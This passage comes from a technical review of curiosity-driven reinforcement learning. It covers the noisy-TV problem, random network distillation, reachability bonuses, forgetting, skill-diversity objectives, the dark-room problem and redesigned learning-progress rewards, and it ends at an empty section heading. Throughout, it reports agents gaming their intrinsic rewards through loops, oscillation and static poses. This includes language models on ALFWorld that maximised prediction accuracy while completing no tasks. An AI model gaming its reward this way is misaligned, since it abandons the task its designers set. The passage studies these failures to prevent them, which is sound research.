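A few months later the same problem appeared in an ordinary game. In the paper on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues compared their new bonus with a prediction-error reward. To make the comparison fair, they changed only the prediction problem. For their bonus, a network predicted features of the current screen. For the prediction-error reward, it predicted the same kind of features for the next screen, given the current screen and the action. They expected similar results except where the agent predicting the next screen could exploit randomness in the game.

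The randomness came from the experimental set-up. Atari games are largely deterministic, so an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence of moves. To prevent this, researchers use "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In this experiment, that happened with a probability of 0.25 at each step.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the trained forward-prediction agent moved back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it into the other room, because that depended on whether the action stuck. Similar behaviour appeared in Private Eye and Pitfall!, two other games with sparse rewards.

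Sticky actions affect every step of the game, but the agent chose the boundary because randomness produces a larger squared error there. If a step takes the agent across with a probability of 0.75, the expected error of the best prediction is 0.75 × 0.25 × d², or about 0.19d², where d is the distance between the features of the two possible screens. In the middle of a room, a repeated action moves the character by a few pixels, so d is small. At the boundary, it determines which of two completely different rooms fills the screen, so d is large. The entropy of this event is only 0.56 nats, less than that of a coin toss, but few random events in the game change the picture as much.

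In Montezuma's Revenge, the forward-prediction agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus and 8,152 for random network distillation. The order was the same in Private Eye, with averages of 33, 105 and 8,666. In Venture, however, forward prediction did nearly as well as random network distillation (1,712 against 1,859), while the agent without a bonus scored 0. The exact size of the gaps is uncertain because the paper is inconsistent about which type of policy network the forward-prediction agent used. The evidence for the oscillation comes from watching the agent, without a count of how often it crossed.

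### Removing the randomness from the prediction problem

Of the four sources of prediction error that Burda and colleagues list (too few examples, randomness, an inadequate model and failed training), only a shortage of examples is a good reason to explore. A forward model's error mixes all four, and the two-room oscillation comes from randomness. Random network distillation replaces the question that the network has to answer. If g is the fixed random network and ĝ is the network that learns to copy it, the reward is

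i = ‖ĝ(xₜ₊₁) − g(xₜ₊₁)‖²

A forward model has to predict the result of a coin toss before the coin lands. The copying network receives a picture of the coin after it has landed, and only has to reproduce the numbers that g computes from that picture. Once it has trained on enough pictures of both heads and tails, its error is low for both. Its error falls in the same way for all 30 television channels and for both rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

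This removes error from randomness, because g gives only one answer for each picture. It also removes error from an inadequate model, because the designers can choose a copying network that can represent g, and the picture contains all the information g uses. Failed training remains a source of error, and the method partly relies on it. A perfect training process could find an exact copy of g, and the reward would then vanish everywhere, including in places the agent had never visited. Burda and colleagues raise this objection and answer it with their test on handwritten digits, in which ordinary training did not generalise that far.

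Random events can also keep giving reward when the agent sees too few examples to learn from. Thirty channels soon become familiar, but a screen of 200 random black or white pixels has about 10⁶⁰ possible pictures, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. Whether such a screen stops giving reward depends on how well the copying network generalises from some noise to other noise. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) warn in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* that random network distillation can still give persistently high novelty to random observations. *Curiosity-Critic* therefore tests the method in two versions, one that receives only the agent's row and column in the grid, and so never observes the noise, and one that receives the pixels.

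Using the new bonus without access to the score, the agent consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms in the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. With the score added, the best agent often found 22, and one run visited all 24 and finished the level. The agent also developed a habit of repeatedly playing with moving skulls and other dangerous objects. This habit has a different cause from the oscillation.

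Removing the noise from an agent's reward does not make it plan ahead. Burda and colleagues say that their bonus handles only local exploration, which covers the consequences of short-term decisions. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier ones. The novelty bonus for saving keys is too small to make up for the lost reward, so the agent rarely discovered this strategy.

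### An agent that fired at nothing

Savinov's team found another case by accident. They trained agents in DMLab, a simulator of three-dimensional mazes. Eight of its nine standard actions move or turn the agent, and the ninth fires a weapon. The maze and the textures on its walls changed at the start of every episode, and the agent earned 10 points each time it reached a goal. The prediction-error agent used inverse-dynamics features.

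In the harder mazes, this agent learned to fire until it ran out of ammunition. This habit limited the benefit of curiosity, but the agent still scored slightly better than one without curiosity, with 11.2 against 8.6 when the goal was always far from the start and 2.7 against 1.5 in mazes with doors.

The results changed when the researchers removed the task reward. They divided the map into squares and counted how many the agent visited in an episode. They also trained an agent whose bonus came directly from this count, using map coordinates that the other agents did not have. The "reachability" agent used the researchers' own method.

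| Agent | Coverage with all actions | Coverage without firing |
|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Reachability | 475 | 492 |
| Count of squares visited | 796 | 795 |

The prediction-error agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no reward to learn from. Its coverage rose briefly early in training, then fell as the policy got better at earning its reward.

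Removing the agent's weapon raised its coverage only from 72 to 87, so firing was not the main obstacle. In videos of the agent without the weapon, Savinov and colleagues saw it stay close to walls with varied textures. They suggest that a small movement near a wall changes the view more than the same movement in open space, which makes the next image harder to predict. They did not test this hypothesis, for example by making the walls plain.

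Neither behaviour clearly involves randomness. A wall's texture does not change during an episode, but the agent can't know what the next stretch of wall looks like until it turns. Of the four sources, missing information probably causes this error, although it affects the agent in the same way as a television. Burda and colleagues had warned in their large-scale study that a poor learning algorithm, a limited model or a partial view of the world can all cause "exactly the same problem" as true randomness.

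### Rewarding distance from memory

The method Savinov and colleagues proposed rewards the agent for reaching an observation more than k steps away from everything in its memory. It does not predict the future. Changing the channel or firing a weapon takes one step, so the new view is one step from the old one and earns no reward.

To estimate these distances, the researchers train a reachability network on pairs of observations from the agent's own experience. Pairs that occurred at most k steps apart count as reachable, and pairs that occurred much further apart count as unreachable. The network learns to return a number close to 1 for the first kind and close to 0 for the second. At each step the system compares the current observation with up to 200 stored ones from the same episode and combines the results into a single score C. It uses the 90th percentile of the results because the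 maximum is too sensitive to individual mistakes by the network. For episodes of fixed length, the bonus is

b = α(0.5 − C)

where α sets the scale. The bonus is positive in places that are hard to reach from memory and negative in familiar ones, so the agent loses reward by staying where it has already been. The system stores an observation only if its bonus is positive. If it stored every observation, the current one would always be a single step from the last, and the agent would never earn anything. The memory is empty at the start of each episode.

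The main experiments used k = 5. Values from 2 to 10 gave coverage between 378 and 475, compared with 191 for the agent without curiosity, so the improvement does not depend on choosing exactly 5.

This approach gives no reward for randomness when the random outcomes lie within a few steps of each other. A random event that carried the agent to a distant part of the maze would still earn a reward, which is reasonable because the agent would be somewhere new. Savinov and colleagues also expected the method to work better with hidden information and weak models, since comparing an observation with the past is easier than predicting the future. Errors can instead come from the reachability network, which classified about 93% of held-out pairs correctly.

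The team then tested randomness directly by covering the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. In some versions the agent had an action that switched to a random picture from a set of 3, 10 or 30 animal photographs. In another the screen showed new noise at every step, whatever the agent did. These are average scores in the maze with a distant goal:

| Agent | No television | 3 pictures | 30 pictures | Constant noise |
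|---|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Prediction error | 11.2 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Reachability | 24.7 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 13.4 |
| Reachability, retrained during learning | 40.5 | 20.5 | 16.8 | 26.0 |
| Count of squares visited | 54.3 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 35.5 |

The prediction-error agent did better than the agent without curiosity when there was no television and worse when there was one, as the theory predicts. The scores varied a lot between runs, so the differences between these two agents are only suggestive. Reachability stayed ahead of both, but its score also fell when there was a television. The agent rewarded for visiting squares lost about a third of its score even though nothing on a screen can affect its bonus, so part of every agent's loss must have another cause, perhaps the blocked view. But the first reachability agent lost 70% with 30 pictures, far more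 than a blocked view would explain.

A plausible reason is that the reachability network has to learn from examples that any picture can follow any other, and the number of pairs rises from 3 with 3 pictures to 435 with 30. Until the network has learned them, it classifies some pictures as many steps apart, and the agent earns a bonus for switching between them. The agent whose network kept training during the task lost less, 59%, which fits this explanation.

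### Where the game scores stand now

Later agents have far exceeded the scores from 2018. Mhammedi and Cohan report that their agents averaged 196,312 points in Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and scored 263,111 in their best run. They list about 14,500 for the strongest earlier agent trained on a curiosity reward and 8,152 for random network distillation. In Pitfall!, their agents averaged 101,972, while random network distillation averaged −3.

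Their method still uses the error from random network distillation, but it never trains a policy to maximise it. Many copies of the game run in parallel with mostly random actions. At intervals the program picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties by choosing the one with the most novel screen, and restarts the failed copies from that point. A second stage then trains a policy on the best sequences, using only the game's own rewards. The search failed without the novelty signal, but because no policy learns from that signal, the agent can't learn a loop like the two-room oscillation. An endless supply of new images could still misdirect the search, since points are so rare in these games that novelty often determines which copy is picked. The method also requires a simulator that can return to any earlier state. In Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers had to add a rule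 to stop the search from exploiting a newly discovered bug in the game.

Progress is slower for agents that play a single copy of the game and can't rewind it. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested such an agent on ten games chosen for their difficulty. It achieved the best results so far for agents of this type, with the largest gains in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its median score was 69% of the human level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In Pitfall!, no agent in the comparison finished with a positive score.

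Lintunen and Machado's agent learns skills from an intrinsic reward for changing slowly varying features of the scene, such as which region of the map it is in. They noticed that a countdown timer or passing traffic also changes slowly, so a skill could earn reward for changes it did not cause. To prevent this, they train the features to help identify the agent's actions, much like the inverse-dynamics features in the maze experiment. This helps with a timer, which runs regardless of what the agent does. It would probably not exclude a television with a remote control, because the picture shows whether the agent has pressed the button.

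## What shortcuts remain when nothing in the environment is random?

Curiosity-driven agents would still repeat themselves in an environment with no noise. Some intrinsic rewards rise again after the agent has used them up, and others reach their maximum while the agent stands still.

### Playing with skulls

The agents that played with skulls in Montezuma's Revenge earned their bonus from the copying error in random network distillation. Burda and colleagues report that once an agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in Pitfall! behaved similarly.

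Burda's team suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's past experience. The copying network is trained on them less, so its error stays higher there. A plot of the bonus over one episode fits this explanation. Eight of the spikes they label came when the agent narrowly escaped an enemy, and four when it lost a life. Some of the smaller spikes came from events the agent had already experienced several times.

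Suppose an agent gets a count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has been in a given situation. If it has stood in a safe corridor 1,000,000 times and hung in the air above the skull 10,000 times, the bonus is 0.001 in the corridor and 0.01 above the skull. The agent would need another 990,000 jumps to lower the skull's bonus to the corridor's current level, and every game over sends it back through safe rooms, which raises their counts instead.

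Two design choices may have strengthened the habit. The curiosity reward continued after a game over, so the only penalty for dying was the time the agent took to play its way back. The program also divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the curiosity return varied, which partly offset the bonus's decline over training.

These games did contain randomness, because the experimenters used sticky actions. That may have made the jumps riskier and the states above the skull rarer. But the explanation doesn't depend on randomness, since a difficult jump is rare in a deterministic game too. The explanation is a guess the researchers made from watching the agents. They could have tested it by tracking the bonus near the skull during training.

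Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted. The formula rewards states that are rare in the agent's experience, and the agent found such states. Jumping over the skull probably lowered its score very little, since the habit began after the agent had collected the points within its reach, but the agent was not looking for the next room while it jumped.

An agent can still fall into a reward loop, but the reward slowly fades. Viteri and colleagues prove a version of this for a count-based bonus in their alarm machine, which has only four possible observations. Whatever the agent does, its total bonus grows without limit while its average bonus per step approaches zero. Repeating a familiar trick therefore earns a smaller and smaller bonus, but the bonus never disappears entirely.

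### Endless rallies in Pong

In two-player Pong, Burda and colleagues let a single curious agent control both paddles. Neither side had any reason to beat the other, so the score was meaningless and the researchers measured episode length instead. The rallies grew longer until the emulator reached a limit, began cycling randomly through background colours and stopped responding to the agent's actions.

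The rallies are hard to call a failure, because the agent wasn't trained to win and it learned to return the ball, which is a real skill. Losing a point probably also brings back a familiar starting position, so a prediction-error reward favours keeping the ball in play. Episode length doesn't show whether the later rallies were exploration or a reward loop. The agent was exploring as intended if its forward model was still learning from them, and was in a reward loop if the model had stopped improving and its remaining errors kept producing reward.

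The emulator fault created a noisy-TV problem in a game that had not shown one before, and it arose because the agent played for so long. Once the agent's actions stopped affecting the game, every action led to the same unpredictable colours, so the reward was flat and the policy collapsed. There is no sign that the agent was aiming for the fault, since it could not have learned about it before reaching it.

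### Forgetting makes old places new

Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* that a novelty bonus falls with repetition only as long as the network that produces it remembers where the agent has been. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. If the copying network forgets a room, its error there rises and the agent receives a bonus as though the room were new.

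The researchers demonstrated this on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell's observation was its own list of 32 random numbers. An agent started in the centre and moved at random, but could not step back onto the starting cell. When the researchers returned it to the centre every 200 steps, the error for that cell kept falling. When they never returned it, the error rose. The error also rose when they made each episode 10 steps longer than the last, because the network trained on more and more other cells between visits to the centre.

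The same thing happened in the Atari game James Bond, where the player can only move in one direction. Every episode opens with the same screen, yet the bonus for that screen increased during training.

To measure the harm, Hwang's team switched to visit counts, which let them control the amount of forgetting exactly. At every iteration they multiplied the count N of each observation by a factor γ slightly below 1, and added 1 if the agent had just seen it:

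N ← γN + 1 (if visited), N ← γN (otherwise)

The bonus was 1/√N, and the task was to find a goal in the last of six connected rooms. When the counts did not shrink over time, the agent reached an average task reward of 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse when they shrank by 0.05% per iteration, and at 0.1% its reward was almost zero, about the same as with no bonus.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows why even slight forgetting matters. Assume that one iteration is one step and that γ is 0.999. After 100 visits in quick succession, the bonus for an observation is about 0.1, but if the agent then stays away for 4,600 steps, the count and the bonus both return to about 1. An agent that stays in one place forever can push the count no higher than 1,000, so the bonus there never drops below 0.03. An agent can also create a reward loop without any randomness in the environment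 by touring 1,000 familiar places in a fixed order. The old count for each place mostly fades before the agent returns, so the agent receives a bonus of about 0.8 per step for as long as it continues the tour.

Hwang and colleagues did not observe an agent on such a tour. Their grid agent moved at random, and for the six-room experiment they reported the bonus for the opening view and the task reward, so the loop is an inference from the formula. Their closest evidence comes from James Bond, where they computed the bonus at three stages of training for scenes in which the agent was about to die. The bonus fell between 20 million and 60 million frames but had risen again by 100 million, so the agent was earning extra reward for situations it had already been through.

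They also gave visually different parts of a game their own curiosity models, which the program stored and later recalled. The average score in James Bond rose from 2,946 to 13,073, which suggests that forgetting had lowered the score there. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the same change lowered the average from 210 to 0.

Two papers from 2019 had already reported the problem. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* describes a copying network that learned mainly about recently visited states, and counters this by also training the network on stored older states. *Never Forget* argues that forgetting causes sudden drops in performance after long training with a prediction-error reward.

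A better memory leads to the opposite failure, in which the reward disappears. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), the bonus from random network distillation fades away over time as the copying network adapts. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes a local version called detachment. An agent can use up the bonus near the edge of the area it has explored without taking the actions that lead beyond it, and then it has no incentive to return.

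Some designers make the bonus grow back on purpose. The same paper mentions Dyna-Q+, an agent Richard Sutton built in 1990, whose bonus for a state increased with the time since the agent last visited it. This bonus is sensible if the world can change while the agent is elsewhere, but in a world that never changes, it rewards the agent for revisiting the same states forever.

An agent can also go back and forth after the reward has gone. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) explains that high bonuses from early visits persist in the agent's estimate of an action's value, so agents may get stuck oscillating between neighbouring states. This looks like a reward loop, but the agent is acting on an outdated estimate, which more learning should eventually correct.

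### Skills that differ only by a centimetre

Some intrinsic rewards aim at a repertoire of different behaviours instead of novelty. The best-known method is DIAYN, from *Diversity is All You Need* (2018). It gives the policy a randomly drawn label z, and the policy's behaviour under one label is a "skill". A discriminator q tries to guess the label from the state s that the agent visits, and the agent earns

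i = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that label. With a perfect discriminator, the average of this reward is the mutual information between states and skills:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before seeing the state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely skills, the difference between them is at most log 4, or about 1.39, and the agent reaches this maximum when every state it visits identifies the skill.

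The formula doesn't measure how different the skills are. Two static poses a centimetre apart earn as much reward as a sprint and a somersault, as long as the discriminator can tell the poses apart. *CIC* (2022) illustrates this with four skills on a 10 × 10 grid. If each skill moves the agent to a different neighbouring cell, the mutual information is already at its maximum, even though the agent has explored only 4 of the 100 cells. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) shows two sets of skills that score equally although one covers more of a maze.

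Using more skills doesn't necessarily solve this. With 100 skills on the same grid, the agent could assign one to each cell and so memorise the map without learning anything more general.

The formula can even discourage travel. If all four skills must pass through the same corridor, the discriminator cannot tell them apart there, so q equals p and the reward is zero. Four skills that instead stop in different corners of the first room earn 1.39 per step almost immediately. Belikov notes that DIAYN discourages two skills from visiting the same state.

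*Latent Skill Planning for Exploration and Transfer* (2020) reports a collapse of this kind in a trained agent, which appeared to make the same clockwise turn under every skill label. The paper explains that a robot could encode its skill by lifting its arm 9 cm or 10 cm, a difference that barely changes the motion but is enough for the classifier to tell the skills apart.

DIAYN is partly protected because its full objective also rewards varied actions within each skill. An agent that acts partly at random can't hold an exact pose, so its skills may need to stay further apart to remain recognisable. But the objective doesn't reward useful discoveries. Viteri and colleagues construct a five-state world in which one of the opening actions reveals an unknown fact about how the world works. Even the best possible set of DIAYN skills takes that action at most half the time.

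The most direct repair is to make distance count. *Latent Skill Planning* adds noise to the classifier's input, so that a difference of a centimetre disappears in the noise and the agent has to make its skills more distinct. METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine published in 2023, replaces the mutual information with a measure based on travel. It learns a map φ on which two states one step apart are at most 1 unit apart, and treats each skill z as a direction on that map. The reward is the distance moved in that direction:

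i = (φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)) · z, with ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ ≤ 1

Holding a pose now earns no reward. A skill that moves to the next cell and stops earns at most 1 in total, while one that keeps going for five cells can earn 5. The fix is limited because it measures distance in steps, whether or not the destination is interesting. Pressing a counter 1,000 times to reach 1,000 would count as going far.

Without such a repair, the static skills are a reward loop, because the agent collects the maximum reward at every step and learns nothing more. All sets of skills that the discriminator can recognise perfectly earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a set that covers more ground.

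Empowerment, a related reward, measures how much the agent's actions can influence what it will observe later. In the alarm machine of Viteri and colleagues, an agent maximises empowerment by skipping the inspection and keeping the display on. Its buttons determine which digit appears, so it earns one bit on every display step, or half a bit per step on average because the display alternates with the alarm. The agent already knows how the buttons work, so this is another reward loop, in which it keeps collecting reward for controlling something trivial.

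### The dark room

The rewards discussed so far all encourage agents to seek what is new, different or controllable. An agent rewarded for low surprise instead seeks what is predictable, and the simplest way for it to maximize its reward is to stay where nothing happens.

Philosophers and neuroscientists call this the dark-room problem. It arose as an objection to the free-energy principle, the theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, that organisms act to keep their long-term surprise low. Critics say that an animal that did only this should find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

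The published reply depends on what "surprise" means. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the unpredictability of an agent's states, H[S], from its surprise relative to a model of the world, H[S | m]. A dark room minimises the first, but the second depends on the expectations built into m, which evolution and experience have shaped. Most creatures expect to be fed and watered, so they would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising and try to avoid it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* builds such expectations into the theory as preferences, and notes that a bat might well expect the dark.

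The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since restated the objection, arguing that perception and action must do more than reduce surprise, because the room has limited appeal. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* answers him with the same distinction.

The reply works if the expectations stay fixed. Suppose a creature's model always gives darkness a probability of 0.001 and an ordinary daylight scene a probability of 0.1. Each moment in the dark then has a surprise of −log 0.001, or 6.9, compared with 2.3 for daylight, and the creature leaves. But if the model learns only from what the creature sees, the probability of darkness rises towards 1 during a long stay and the surprise falls towards 0. Minimising surprise therefore keeps the creature out of the room only when its expectations are fixed, and an engineer can't rely on the reply for an agent built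 without such expectations.

### What surprise-minimising agents did

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built an agent of this kind. Its reward is

i = log p(s)

where p is a model fitted to the states that the agent has seen so far in the current episode. Familiar states pay more, and in the basic version the model starts each episode with no preferences. The researchers wrote that such an agent may find trivial solutions in static environments, so they chose ones that become chaotic if the agent does nothing.

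The reward worked well in these environments. The surprise-minimising agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because an untidy pile of blocks keeps producing new patterns while an empty board looks familiar. It dodged fireballs in the shooting game Doom and kept a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff, whereas agents rewarded for novelty made the humanoid jump off. It could also accept surprise now to avoid it later. In a haunted house, it learned to search for the door to a room that its pursuers could not enter, though it needed an added novelty bonus to discover the room.

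Randomness therefore has the opposite effect here from its effect on a prediction-error agent. The unpredictable blocks and fireballs force the agent to learn skills, and without them it would have nothing to do.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues, 2021) tested the same reward in small mazes where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agent stayed in the empty rooms or turned to face a wall. In the Atari tests, it did best in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road and surprise is low when cars don't hit it. It did poorly in the other games, where it hid from enemies. An agent facing a wall is in a reward loop because it gets close to the highest possible reward at every step for as long as it keeps still.

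A reward for accurate prediction can lead to the same room by a different route. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator, and asked them to predict what they would observe next. A successful task earned 10 points. The prediction reward at each step was

i = 0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

where Φ is the accuracy of the prediction, between 0 and 1. The terms cancel when added up, so the total over a whole episode can never exceed 0.1. Such a small reward looks harmless next to 10 points.

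The training algorithm amplified the effect of the prediction reward. It compares several attempts at the same task and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. When every attempt fails, most of the differences come from the prediction reward, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them large. Cutting the prediction reward to a tenth of its size made no difference, because the standard deviation shrank along with it.

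All eleven runs with this setup collapsed. In ALFWorld, the models ended up predicting their observations with an accuracy of 1.0, but they used all 50 steps of each episode and completed no tasks. When Wang removed the division from the start of training, the success rate was 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for models trained without the prediction reward.

In this dark room, the reward eventually disappears because the formula rewards gains in accuracy, and perfect accuracy can't improve. The models got no more reward from prediction and failed every attempt at the task, so neither reward could lead them out of that state. Removing the division at that point did not help them recover.

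## Which redesigned curiosity rewards resist these shortcuts?

Most redesigns are meant to reward an agent only for errors that further learning can remove, so that it gets no reward for watching random pixels or revisiting a familiar corridor. This is difficult because the agent can observe the size of an error but not how much of it will eventually go away. Every method has to estimate that amount, and a bad estimate can bring the old shortcuts back.

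### Rewarding the drop in error

The oldest redesign is learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 and which rewards an agent for the drop in its model's error. In the one-step version that *Curiosity-Critic* uses as a baseline, the program measures the model's error on an observation, trains the model once on that observation, and measures the error again.

This version's weakness is that it tests the model on the observation the model has just trained on. Take the 200 random pixels from that paper's grid, where the best prediction for each pixel is 0.5 and the error is always 7.07. Suppose one training step moves every prediction 5% of the way towards the picture the agent has just seen. The error on that picture falls from 7.07 to 6.72, so the agent earns 0.35. But the next picture is unrelated to the last one, and the expected error on it rises slightly, to 7.08. The agent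 has earned a reward even though its model got worse, and this can happen on every visit. The reward fades only if the training steps shrink as evidence accumulates. If the model kept a running average of all the pictures, the reward would fall to about 0.07 after 100 visits.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner used a steadier measure in 2007. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) describe it in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* as the rate of change of the prediction error within regions of the sensorimotor space (groups of similar situations and actions). If the average error in one region has recently fallen from 0.8 to 0.5, the agent earns reward there. It earns nothing in a region containing a television, where the error stays at 0.7.

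Detecting a small improvement in average error takes a lot of data. If single errors have a standard deviation of about 1, the difference between two averages of n errors each is uncertain by about √(2/n). To measure an improvement of 0.01 with an uncertainty of 0.01, the agent needs 20,000 errors from before the change and 20,000 from after it, and by then the model may have changed again. Blad and colleagues saw a related problem when they tested a reward based on changes in each task's average error. The reward resisted noise, but the agent's choices oscillated and it learned more slowly than an agent that chose tasks at random.

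### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues developed a version of the learning-progress reward for neural networks, inspired by how people explore. They report that a 2021 study by Ten, Kaushik, Oudeyer and Gottlieb found that people monitor their learning progress as they explore and tend to look at what teaches them most. But Modirshanechi and colleagues found that people keep returning to random outcomes. Both findings could be true if learning progress is one motive among several.

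Hou's team define the noisy-TV problem by splitting each observation into two parts:

o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

The first part follows from the new state s′ and the action a, and the second is noise unrelated to how the environment works. The definition covers both a television that is always on and one that the agent switches on.

The method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and the program records the logarithm of its mean squared error. An error model learns to predict, from the current observation and action, how large that logarithm was before the dynamics model's last update. The reward is

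i = (expected log error of the previous model) − (log error of the current model)

The current model makes its prediction before it trains on the new observation, so the agent can't earn reward from the self-testing effect described above. On pure noise, the actual error is sometimes above and sometimes below the expected error, and the reward should average zero.

Because of the logarithm, halving the squared error gives a reward of 0.69 whether the error falls from 2 to 1 or from 0.0002 to 0.0001. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect, which could let an agent keep earning reward from a scene it has practically mastered, as long as the error keeps shrinking by the same proportion. In practice, a network's error usually stops shrinking at some point, which would end the reward.

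Hou and colleagues prove that, under a simple noise model, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. This lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger gain always earns a larger reward, so they go beyond their theorem when they call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain.

The simplest test used pairs of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image again, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both kinds of pair reached zero after about 150 training steps, compared with about 400 for a rival method that discounts noise.

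Agents explored a three-room virtual maze with 2,176 reachable states and no task reward. One version of the maze had a wall of flickering pixels, and another replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever it chose to stand still. Learning Progress Monitoring reached the most states in both noisy versions, with 1,434 and 1,340. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states did best with 1,276. Learning Progress Monitoring nearly matched it with about 1,269, a figure inferred from the paper's reported average across all three versions.

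The method's cost is clearer in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. The table gives the share of the state space that each agent visited:

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
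| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but four of the six other methods in the full comparison beat it when there was no noise. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each method had five runs and Learning Progress Monitoring's results varied by about 15 percentage points.

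The team also trained agents on three Atari games, this time with the game score as part of the reward. Each game had a normal version and a noisy version, where idle actions brought up random photographs. Their method did best in four of the six versions. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and raised it by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best on normal Space Invaders lost its entire score when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, the team's agent began scoring within 20 million steps, while the other methods took 40 million or more. Its intrinsic reward had decayed by then but jumped when the agent entered a new area, as the designers intended.

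### Subtracting the expected noise

A model can also learn how unpredictable each situation is and take that off the reward. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, call agents of this kind aleatoric mapping agents, after the statistical term for uncertainty that more data can't remove. Their network predicts a mean μ and a variance v for every part of the next observation s′, and the reward is

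i = ‖s′ − μ‖² − w × (sum of the predicted variances)

where w is a weight. To train the network, they minimise, for each part of the observation,

(s′ − μ)² / v + b × log v

A large error adds only a small penalty if the network predicted a large variance, but the second term penalizes large predicted variances. The number b, which the paper calls the uncertainty budget, sets the strength of that second penalty.

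A short calculation, not in the paper, shows how the two settings interact. If the true variance is V, the loss is lowest when the network predicts v = V/b. The average reward for watching pure noise is then

V × (1 − w/b)

When w and b are both 1, the agent earns no reward from the noise. If b is 10 instead, the network predicts a tenth of the true variance, and the agent still earns 90% of the reward that the noise would give it under a plain prediction-error reward.

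The researchers varied both settings in a small maze where one action filled about half of the agent's next view with random values. The third column below comes from the formula, and the last two give the number of new states that the agent found:

| w | b | Average pay for noise, in theory | New states without TV | New states with TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | −19V | 115 | 107 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −9V | 100 | 92 |
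| 0.5 | 0.1 | −4V | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 85 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.9V | 44 | 3 |

The agent failed even at the setting that should balance exactly. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the sparse observations in this maze made the network tend to predict too little variance, which leaves a positive reward for noise. They also clipped the reward to between 0 and 1, which probably contributed. If the reward fluctuates around zero, clipping removes the negative values, so the average becomes positive and the agent is again rewarded for watching the television.

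The settings that worked subtract far more than the true noise. At w = 1 and b = 0.1, the agent gets no reward unless the squared error is about ten times what the network predicts. This protects against noise, but it could also hide modest errors that the model might have learned to correct. In Super Mario Bros., the setting that took the agent furthest without a television (a distance of 1,092) did worst with one (451), so a designer who tuned the agent without noise would have picked the setting most vulnerable to it.

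The paper also describes an agent trapped by randomness in an unmodified game. In Bank Heist, the player drives through mazes robbing banks, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the screen. An agent rewarded for prediction errors in inverse-dynamics features drove in and out of the maze endlessly, dropping dynamite without being able to predict when it would explode. When the researchers subtracted the predicted variance in the same feature space, the agent escaped this loop. A version that worked directly on pixels learned that the police don't chase a player who robs no banks, so it could explore undisturbed for very long episodes. Four of its five runs explored well, and the fifth stopped exploring.

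Variance estimates are least reliable in places unlike the training data, which are the places an explorer needs to judge. This method also reached only 33% coverage in Hou's Mountain Car test, even without noise, which suggests that it doesn't transfer easily to new environments.

### Learning how much error will remain

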